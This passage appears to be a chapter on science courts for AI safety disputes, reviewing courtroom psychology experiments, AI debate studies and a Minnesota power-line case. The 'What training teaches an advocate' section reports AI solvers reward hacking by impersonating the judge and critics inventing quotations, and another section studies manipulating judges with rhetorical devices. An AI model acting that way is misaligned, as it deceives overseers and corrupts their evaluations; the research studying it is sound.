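In the models in the previous section, judges draw the right conclusion from an advocate's silence, and advocates search for evidence exactly as hard as is in their interest. Since the early 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested such assumptions by asking people to play judge, advocate or witness under different procedures. Their results are less favourable to advocates than the theory is, mostly because of what advocates leave out.

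### Judges with a prior opinion

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that opposing advocates keep a judge from settling too early on a familiar explanation. In 1972 the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their colleague Allan Lind tested this in the first of a series of experiments at the University of North Carolina. They wrote a case about a tavern brawl in which a man used force against an attacker, and condensed it into fifty factual statements. Half of the statements suggested that self-defence justified the force, and the rest that it didn't. College students acted as judges, and the researchers led half of them to expect a guilty defendant by telling them about similar cases.

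In the adversarial version, two students sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense" and read out twenty-five statements each. In the other version, one student read out all fifty, still sorted into the two groups. The procedure made no significant difference to judges without a prior expectation. Among judges who expected guilt, significantly more found the defendant guilty after hearing one presenter than after hearing two. This gap was widest halfway through, when they had heard only the statements against him. Perhaps the word "prosecution" reminded judges in the adversarial version that a defence was coming.

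The comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), accepted this result but denied that it showed which procedure is better at finding the truth. The judges had to take all fifty statements as true, so the exercise was closer to hearing closing speeches than to weighing evidence. Nobody knew whether the force was lawful, so the judges who followed their bias may have been right. A procedure that makes convictions rarer will reduce wrongful convictions, but it may increase total errors. Similarly, if the judges of an AI system arrived expecting it to be dangerous, a procedure that weakened this expectation would reduce wrongful retention but might increase wrongful clearance.

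Damaska also pointed out that the judge in the single-presenter version only listened, whereas a judge in a real inquisitorial court questions the witnesses. To do that she has to read the file first, which leads her to form a theory and become more receptive to evidence that fits it. Members of a consensus panel also read the file and ask the questions, so this bias may be stronger in them than the experiment measured.

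### What advocates look for and what they leave out

Supporters of adversarial procedure often say that it brings out more facts. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this claim with 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in another brawl case. Each student could buy facts from the experimenter in five rounds, at a price that rose with every purchase, and then chose which facts to send to the judge. Half the students represented a client and expected more money if the client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experiment also varied whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student found favoured that student's side.

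The advocates bought about as many facts as the neutral lawyers when the evidence was balanced or favoured their client. When only a quarter of the evidence helped their client, they bought 26 facts on average, against about 20 for neutral lawyers in the same position. They then sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their client, while the neutral lawyers passed on nearly the same mix they had found. About the same number of different facts reached the judge under every arrangement, between 18 and 20.

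Lind and colleagues then paired the students' choices to see what a judge would have received. The first figure in each cell is the share of facts favouring one side, which in the mixed arrangement is the advocate's side.

| Who investigates and presents | Judge receives, if the facts found split 50–50 | Judge receives, if the facts found split 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | about 50–50 | about 25–75 |
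| One advocate and one neutral lawyer | 60–40 | about 33–67 |
| Two opposing advocates | about 50–50 | about 36–64 |

Having two advocates therefore helps whichever side has the weaker evidence. Lind and colleagues saw this as protection against an unlucky sample, since the first facts found may not be typical of all the facts. They also acknowledged that if the sample is typical, the stronger side's case will look weaker than it is. The experiment can't show which effect matters more, because no judge gave a verdict and the case had no correct answer. But if most of the tests on an AI system had gone badly, a hearing with two advocates might make the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was.

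The mixed arrangement is the one that should worry a consensus panel, because it favoured the advocate's side whatever the facts were. When 75 per cent of the facts supported that side, 88 per cent of those the judge received did. A panel that hears a developer's own experts and has only neutral staff to oppose them is in a similar position. The panel could add an opposing advocate or stop the developer from choosing the evidence.

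A later laboratory study, *Information Gatekeepers*, examined how long opposing parties keep paying for evidence. The participants behaved much as theory predicted, though they erred more often by searching too long than by stopping too soon. They searched more when their own costs were low and their opponent's were high. In a dispute over an AI system, the developer can usually run another test more cheaply than its critic can, so this finding is another reason to pay for the critic's tests.

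Advocates can also change what witnesses say. Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, had students who had witnessed a fight talk to a "lawyer" before they testified. Witnesses interviewed by a lawyer for one side gave testimony that leaned towards that side. In a second experiment, the effect came mainly from lawyers who scored high on a personality measure of willingness to manipulate others. Vidmar and Laird (1983) left out the interview and only told witnesses which side had called them, which was enough to tilt their accounts.

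A scientist who testifies about published data relies less on memory than a witness to a fight does, but still has to interpret the data. In a 2013 study of whether experts' interpretations favour the side that hires them, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence, even though they were using standard scoring instruments. Murrie told UVA Health, in *Bias in the Courtroom*, that most people in the field really do try to be objective.

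Lind and colleagues had seen hints of the same thing. Advocates who faced another advocate sent the judge slightly more facts that were unfavourable to their own side, and the researchers suspected that the advocates had misread those facts as helpful. According to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology, an adversarial role distorts people's beliefs and judgements as well as their reading of the evidence. Spamann (2024) notes that the bias lasts after people give up the role and no longer have any reason to favour that side. This supports Kantrowitz's rule that advocates should not judge, and suggests extending it to people who used to be advocates in the same dispute. It also counts against putting a developer's former consultants on a panel, even if they have no remaining financial interest.

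### Finding a fact that one side is hiding

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) describes a series of experiments in which two participants disputed a stake before a third, the referee. Unlike anyone in the brawl experiments, one party was hiding a decisive fact. This party, "Mr. Wrong", should have lost, and the fact would have discredited him. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the evidence and the referee was passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

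The better procedure depended on what the opponent, "Mr. Right", knew. When only Mr. Wrong had information about the fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue to what the fact was, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts. This makes sense, because Mr. Right has a strong motive to uncover the fact but needs a clue to know what to ask.

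This is probably the most useful result in the literature for an AI hearing. It agrees with the theoretical argument for giving the critic access to the system, and it suggests that a critic with only partial knowledge may still be useful. A critic who knows that a developer tested whether its system would copy itself to another computer can demand the result, even if she has never seen the system. If she doesn't know that the test took place, the judges would do better to question the developer themselves. A public register of tests would let her find out which tests had been run.

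*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) examined cases in which the fact stayed hidden. The inquisitorial referees were more accurate, and the adversarial ones were more inclined to divide the stake equally. The participants did not reason like the adversarial judges in Shin's model, who do well in such cases because they learn from a party's silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found a similar weakness in a simpler game, where many people were not suspicious enough of a player who withheld a number.

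A science court should therefore have a written rule on the burden of proof, so that judges don't have to work out for themselves what a missing test implies. The rule might say that a claim fails if the developer has not produced a specified test. The court also needs a rule on compromise rulings, because a judge who can't decide whether a system is safe may be tempted to approve it with conditions that nobody has shown to be adequate.

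Other laboratory games have had mixed results with competing experts. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson gave decision-makers several advisers with interests of their own. The advisers exaggerated, and the decision-makers usually learned only part of the information, although in theory they could have learned all of it. In Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), however, competition between two experts produced enough truthful statements to improve jurors' decisions. Penalties for lying, or a threat of verification, improved the decisions further.

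In all these games the hidden information is simple, and its meaning is obvious once it comes out. But disclosing an internal test of an AI system might start a new argument about what the test measured. Block and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about how to get a developer to produce a document than about how to get judges to understand it.

### Why Thibaut and Walker wanted no advocates in science

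Thibaut and Walker's *A Theory of Procedure* (1978) drew on their experiments and recommended adversarial hearings for lawsuits but not for scientific questions. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) explains that their argument starts by distinguishing disputes about truth from disputes about justice. In a dispute about truth, which Thibaut and Walker called a cognitive conflict, everyone gains from a correct answer and loses from a wrong one, so all the parties want the truth. Scientific inquiry was their model case. In a conflict of interest, such as a quarrel over an inheritance, one party's gain is the other's loss. The parties will never agree that an answer is correct, so the best a court can offer is a fair outcome reached by a fair process.

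The second part of the argument concerns who controls the evidence. If the parties control it, each can present its side in full and is more likely to feel that the process was fair, but what they present may be biased. A neutral investigator can follow a single plan of inquiry, which makes relevant evidence easier to find and track. Thibaut and Walker therefore wanted an inquisitorial administrative body to settle scientific questions. For the rare disputes that involve both truth and justice, they proposed two stages, each with a suitable procedure. Like Kantrowitz, they thought the facts should have their own forum, but they wanted it to be inquisitorial.

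Their own evidence was more mixed than this suggests. In the 1973 experiment, neutral lawyers passed on a more accurate picture than advocates did, but in the 1972 experiment, advocates protected the defendant from a biased judge.

The recommendation also depends on treating a public scientific dispute as a cognitive conflict, in which both sides want only the right answer, as two astronomers may when they disagree about the distance to a star. An AI developer shares everyone's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but if it has spent billions of dollars on a system, it would also lose a great deal from a public finding that the system must stay switched off. A dispute over that system's safety therefore looks like a mixed dispute by Thibaut and Walker's definitions. An inquisitorial first stage could still work, provided the investigator had the power to get evidence from an unwilling developer.

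In Sevier's experiments, members of the public saw a "whodunit" murder case as mainly about truth, although Thibaut and Walker had classed all legal cases as conflicts of interest. They also associated inquisitorial procedures with accuracy and adversarial ones with fair treatment, and were more willing to accept a tribunal whose procedure suited the dispute. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014), which reports an earlier set of experiments, proposed a court with features of both procedures. Litigants preferred it to other proposals for protecting scientific evidence, and thought it more accurate and more legitimate.

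These experiments measure whether people would trust a ruling, but people can trust a court that rules wrongly. Trust also varies between countries. In a study that Sevier cites, Americans thought the adversarial procedure fairer and Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial one. Governments that had jointly banned general autonomous AI might therefore disagree about what kind of hearing could lift the ban.

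### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

None of the courtroom experiments included a consensus panel, so evidence on how adversarial methods compare with consensus has to come from research on business decisions. That research has mostly studied two ways of organising disagreement. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a proposed plan but doesn't have to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup draws up a plan, a second draws up a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and they debate the two before the whole group decides.

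Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus. Groups of business students worked on a company case, and raters judged the quality of their recommendations and assumptions. Both methods did better than consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together, and more accepting of their group's decisions. A 1989 follow-up by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner studied managers instead of students and again found that organised disagreement produced better decisions.

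Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis of the experiments then available found that devil's advocacy did better than the "expert approach", in which decision-makers receive one expert's plan with no criticism attached. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was inconclusive. A consensus panel is a stronger alternative than a single expert's plan because its members can criticise one another, so Schwenk's result is weaker evidence against panels than it may seem.

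It also seems to matter whether critics believe what they argue. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared people who really held a minority view with people assigned to argue for it. The real dissenters stimulated more original thinking in the rest of the group than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate tested. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up more arguments for the view they already held. Presumably it is easy to discount an objection from someone who was assigned to make it.

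Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Having a member who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

These findings suggest that the 1976 task force was right to use committed partisans as case managers. An AI company that asks some of its own staff to argue against a release is using the weaker method, unless it picks people who already have doubts.

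But this research also suggests that choosing members who disagree could improve a panel without a hearing. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which each member had only part of the information, and nobody's part pointed to the best candidate. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even if every member was wrong at the start, because they shared more of what they knew and discussed it more thoroughly. Such a panel might therefore gain much of what a science court offers, as long as its members don't need information that only the developer has.

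### From student juries to scientists

Most of this work used students, but training doesn't remove all the effects, since Murrie's forensic experts were experienced professionals and some of the business studies used managers. The tasks are a bigger problem. A student judge could understand the tavern brawl in a few minutes, and nobody had to question the facts. A judge in a science court would have to decide whether a test of an AI system's honesty measured honesty, or whether the system could tell that it was being tested.

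Researchers can only measure accuracy if they know the right answer. The experimenters built one into the hiring experiment and Block and colleagues' games, but the business cases had only raters' opinions of quality. A recommendation that mentions more objections may impress raters without being any more likely to succeed. People would hold a hearing on a novel technical claim because nobody knows the answer yet.

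The consensus groups in these studies were also poor stand-ins for a scientific panel. They consisted of a few students talking for about an hour, with no staff, no outside reviewers, and no time to request more data. The hearings differed just as much from the 1976 plan, and none tested its written exchange of factual statements.

A closer test would use technical disputes that later evidence has settled. Scientists from adjacent fields would see only the papers available at the time. Some would hear advocates, others would sit on panels, and the organisers would compare the results. The disputes would have to be obscure so that participants didn't remember how they ended. For AI, the organisers could plant a fault in a system and see which procedure was more likely to find it, though this would test only the kinds of fault they had thought to plant.

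## Experiments with AI debaters and weaker judges

Researchers who study AI debate usually choose questions with known answers so they can count how often the judge is right. They also make sure the judge knows less than the advocates, as the judges of an advanced AI system would. They want to find out whether people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, but their results are also the closest thing to a quantitative test of a science court for AI.

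### One adviser who may be wrong

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, a baseline in which the judge hears only one adviser, the consultant. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. Researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a false one the other half, and the consultant argues for the assigned answer. The judge can ask questions but doesn't know whether that answer is correct. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of ordinary AI training, in which people reward whatever sounds true to them. It also resembles a developer briefing a regulator with no opposing expert present.

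Like the lone expert in the business studies, a consultant is a weaker baseline for debate than a consensus panel. When debate beats consultancy, it shows that a judge who would otherwise depend on one adviser benefits from a second, opposing one. None of the experiments below compared debate with a panel, so they don't show that debate would beat one.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

The first tests with people used hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had human debaters argue for opposing answers, in debates of one or two turns, for judges who didn't have full access to the text. The debates did not make the judges significantly more accurate.

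Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but allowed longer exchanges and recruited better debaters. Twelve of their nineteen participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge never saw, and each defended one of two answers to a question about it. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could therefore see at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story in each round. She decided when to stop. She lost nothing if she ended certain of the right answer and a full point if she ended at even odds, plus a twentieth of a point for each extra round.

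Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, and the debates were 68 per cent as long as the consultancies. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 per cent of the mistaken consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as advocates become more skilled. If so, a regulator who relies on a developer's account alone will be more likely to be misled when an advanced AI system helps to write it.

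In a third of the debates that were judged incorrectly, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, so the debaters could not answer her final reasoning. A science court could avoid this by showing both sides a provisional ruling and letting them reply.

The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, since the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't design the consultancy baseline until June. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human advocates, debate and consultancy did equally well. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to appear.

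In 2024 Khan and colleagues got better results with AI debaters arguing about texts the judges could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but it was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

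Debate helped most when the advocates could read something the judge couldn't. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), some of the gain in the hidden-text studies probably came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her check an argument. A hearing on an AI system would need both kinds of help. Its judges would not have read most of the developer's test records, and the advocates could point them to the important ones. The judges would then have to decide what those tests measured, with the records in front of them. The hidden-text experiments are weak evidence that debate would help with that.

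In the hidden-text studies, both debaters had read the story. If only the developer has seen the records, a hearing more closely resembles consultancy, with the addition of a critic who can object but can't check the developer's claims against the records. Like the theory and Block and colleagues' experiments, these results therefore support giving the critic access to the system.

### When the judge can see everything

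Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. No model had to argue against its own assessment. This made the test fairer, because a consultant forced to argue for a wrong answer half the time is an artificially bad adviser.

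The last column of the table shows how much the judge's score changed when the critic took part. The score averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones.

| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone (debater / judge) | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 |
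| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |

The gain was large in three pairings and absent in two. In the first three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judges did much less checking once they had a critique, summarising the objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. But the finding suggests a danger for a science court, whose judges come from adjacent fields and may defer to an eminent critic instead of working through her objection.

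Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. In a hearing, that would mean clearing fewer unsafe systems while holding back about as many safe ones as before.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, since almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. If that holds for human judges, a court short of money should fund one well-researched written critique before days of oral argument.

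### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) examined how people and AI models judge disputed factual claims, which tend to arouse stronger feelings than programming problems. Rahman and colleagues divided the judges into those whose prior beliefs agreed with the mainstream view and those who were sceptical of it, and concluded that debate helped the judges assess the claims.

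Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with 507 human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life". In each condition, about half the participants began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, is likely to wrongly answer a more specific question about American policy towards them. Each participant answered a specific question, read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns each, and then answered again.

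Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. In the consultancy condition it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. The 16-point gain probably overstates the advantage of debate, because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it. If some first answers were guesses, the debate group's accuracy would also tend to rise towards 50 per cent without any help. Even after debate, judges got more than four in ten questions wrong, though each had only two possible answers.

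The judges' confidence was more informative. Judges who had read a debate, including those who went on to a group discussion, answered correctly 61 per cent of the time. When they were at least 75 per cent confident, they were correct 74 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 per cent improved accuracy by only one more point and excluded almost three-quarters of the answers. The 1976 plan allowed judges to find that the evidence doesn't support a ruling. Judging by these figures, they should probably use that option often.

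Carro and colleagues also tested several ways of combining judges, which is the most direct evidence on panels in this literature. When they combined individual answers by vote, group accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it. When they weighted the votes by confidence, it rose from 46 to 65 per cent. In a separate condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent. That fits Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that members judge separately, but strangers talking for up to ten minutes are a poor model of a scientific committee that meets for a year.

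### Winning with rhetoric

Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater could gain an advantage from style. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one AI accuse the real culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to keep to the facts of the story. Then they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The rewritten speeches used one of four devices:

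- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to adjust later judgements towards what they heard first;
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- technical or legal jargon that adds no information;
- greater length, with an additional supporting reason.

The researchers applied each device to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the other side in others. They had 68 debates in total, counting two versions of every combination and one unaltered debate per story. They recruited 400 people online to judge one debate each, paid a small bonus for a correct verdict, and kept 369 after excluding those who read too fast or failed a check on the story.

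The devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. A side that would otherwise have won 50 verdicts in 100 would win about 59.

No single device had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and each was based on only a fraction of the judges. The result for length is also hard to interpret, since a judge who is swayed by an extra reason isn't necessarily making a mistake.

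Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate before the experiment, and the researchers used it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the devices' effect after this screening, and an average debater using them might achieve less. But a determined advocate would also do some screening, by rehearsing in front of a practice judge.

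A more serious problem is that the opponent could not respond to the devices. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged to keep everything else constant, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. An opponent is supposed to do both. Without that help, only 30 per cent of judges could say afterwards which side had used a device, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side (48 per cent against 63 per cent). An opponent who identified the device might therefore remove some of its advantage.

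The researchers also did not compare debate with any other procedure. A consultant or a developer's report can use jargon too, and a panel might be just as easy to impress, so the result is more a reason to be cautious about human judges than a reason to use a panel.

Judges were also right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the first pair may have been easier. A court could still easily guard against an order effect by having half the judges read the critic's case before the developer's.

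Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who didn't. Better judges may be more likely to look for such evidence, or looking for it may improve their judgment. The 1976 plan's written lists of factual statements would at least direct everyone's attention to it.

### What training teaches an advocate

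Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what AI advocates learn when they are rewarded only for winning. Their solver answered mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. In one version the solver faced the judge alone, and in the other a critic, played by the same model, argued that the solution was wrong.

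Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Researchers call this reward hacking. The solver declared problems flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

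The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy holding steady after the peak than on this two-point gain. In real use, nobody would know the right answers, so nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

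But the critic learned to fool the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Even then it often complained about ambiguities in the wording of the problem. The researchers told some critics to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training critics often conceded, but by the end they rarely did, whatever their instructions, because training didn't reward conceding. The law students in Lind and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly, withholding unfavourable facts when they expected more money for winning.

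When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic went further and invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and refocused it on the mathematics, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which matches Elasky and colleagues' result. The right of reply seems to matter most when the judge can't check the critic's claims, and judges of an advanced AI system would often be in that position. This supports Fluet and Lanzi's case for re-examination. Length limits and verified quotations also look worthwhile, although a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault.

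The good results depend on how the experiment is set up. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with easier problems, and the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured, but this was harder to learn than finding fault, and the critic learned only slowly.

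### Could an AI sit as judge?

An AI judge could read every test log and would have no career in a neighbouring field to protect. But so far, AI judges have gained less from debate than people have. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the human judges.

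Researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposite beliefs about a topic and had them deliberate in panels of three. When the panels had to reach consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. The drop was largest, from 93 to 82 per cent, on panels where most members began with the true belief. Judges in the minority changed their answers more than half the time, compared with about one time in twenty for judges in the majority. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58 to 64 per cent during deliberation. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that initial disagreement also helped human groups. A court that used AI judges should take them from several developers and count their votes separately.

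All these questions had definite answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined a kind of judgement closer to what a safety hearing would need. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals for safety experiments. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had rated one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They then asked AI models which proposal the researcher had preferred.

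The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

Some of the models' mistakes would be serious in a judge. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. This mattered less on pairs written for different questions, where Fable 5 reached 69 per cent. That result is one reason Baig and colleagues think future models could match people.

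The human figure of 77 per cent is less impressive than it looks because it describes agreement on the clearest cases. Before discussion, pairs of researchers judging the same proposals agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised that to 68 per cent, and choosing pairs of proposals with a wide gap in scores raised it to 77. Discussion does seem to have helped, because the comparison was with researchers who had taken part in a different conversation. The discussion cleared up some simple errors, such as a misread proposal.

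A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal. A science court would allow far more time.

### From known answers to forecasts

A claim that a new AI system will be safe for a year is a forecast, so nobody at the hearing can check it against a known answer. Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences as their standard because they faced the same problem: much safety research concerns systems that nobody has built. If the researchers share a mistake, a model that matches their preferences perfectly will repeat it.

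Both sides in a hearing may also be wrong about what matters. A developer and a critic might argue about whether a system could escape from its data centre, when the real danger is that its users will come to trust it with decisions it makes badly. In most of the debate experiments, the researchers gave one advocate the correct answer, so the judge could do well by choosing the better case. Where a critic responded to a model's own solution, the solution could be wrong, but the judge only had to accept or reject it. A debate between two wrong answers might still expose faults in both, but none of these experiments tested that.

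Judges in experiments can also learn from their errors. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every session so that they could adjust. Judges ruling on the safety of an AI system might wait years to find out whether they were right, and might never find out if their ruling kept the system switched off.

A court could give its judges some of that practice with forecasts that resolve quickly. Before each hearing, judges might state the probability that outside testers will break a system's safeguards within ninety days, and the court could score them by the rule Michael and colleagues used. The scores would identify judges who are overconfident or easily impressed. They would be a much weaker measure of how well judges assess whether the yearly chance of a fatal incident is below one in 100,000, because even a thousand forecasts about that risk would probably include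 no fatal incident to score them on.

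## Attempts to hold science courts since 1976

Either side in a public dispute can refuse to take part in a science court. Refusals ended the most serious attempt to hold one, over a power line in Minnesota. Smaller trials went ahead in a federal fusion programme and at several universities, but none included every part of the 1976 plan.

### Why the federal test lapsed

In the autumn of 1976 a federal experiment looked likely whoever won the presidency, since Ford and Carter had both endorsed the principle. According to Jurs, the National Science Foundation was preparing to accept bids for a test in January 1977. Carter's administration then let the plan drop without comment. Mazur thought the new White House had nothing against the idea but was busy with other things. Kantrowitz said that politicians and scientists in Washington voiced support for new procedures but would not help to create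 an institution that "might not be easy to control".

Both explanations may be right. The task force had belonged to Ford's advisers, so after the inauguration nobody in the White House had much reason to push for its plan. Kantrowitz's suspicion is hard to check, because officials would do nothing whether they feared an independent body or had no time for it. But it fits later events, in which the side with the advantage usually tried to avoid a hearing.

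### The Minnesota power line

In 1973 two electricity cooperatives announced plans to build a coal-fired power station in North Dakota and send its electricity to Minnesota along a 400-kilovolt direct-current line. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota Powerline Construction Oral History Project* (1981) counts 659 towers on the property of 476 Minnesota landowners. According to *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a November 1978 Physics Today news column that also covered science courts, federal agencies refused to allow the line beside interstate highways because it would be "unsightly", and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The line therefore went through farmland, often diagonally.

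The political scientist Paul Wellstone, later a US senator, described the planning of the power line in a 1981 WFMT radio interview, *Paul Wellstone reads from and discusses his book "Powerline"*. Consultants studying possible routes scored each kind of land by how strongly the line should avoid it, giving highways five, airports four, sizeable towns three and farmland zero.

Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976 and inherited the dispute. His staff sorted the complaints into three groups: how much the cooperatives were paying for land, whether they had followed the law in choosing the route, and whether the line would harm people's health. They thought the courts and the legislature could deal with money and procedure. In March 1977, Perpich publicly proposed a science court for the health question, and officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation said they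 were willing to pay for it.

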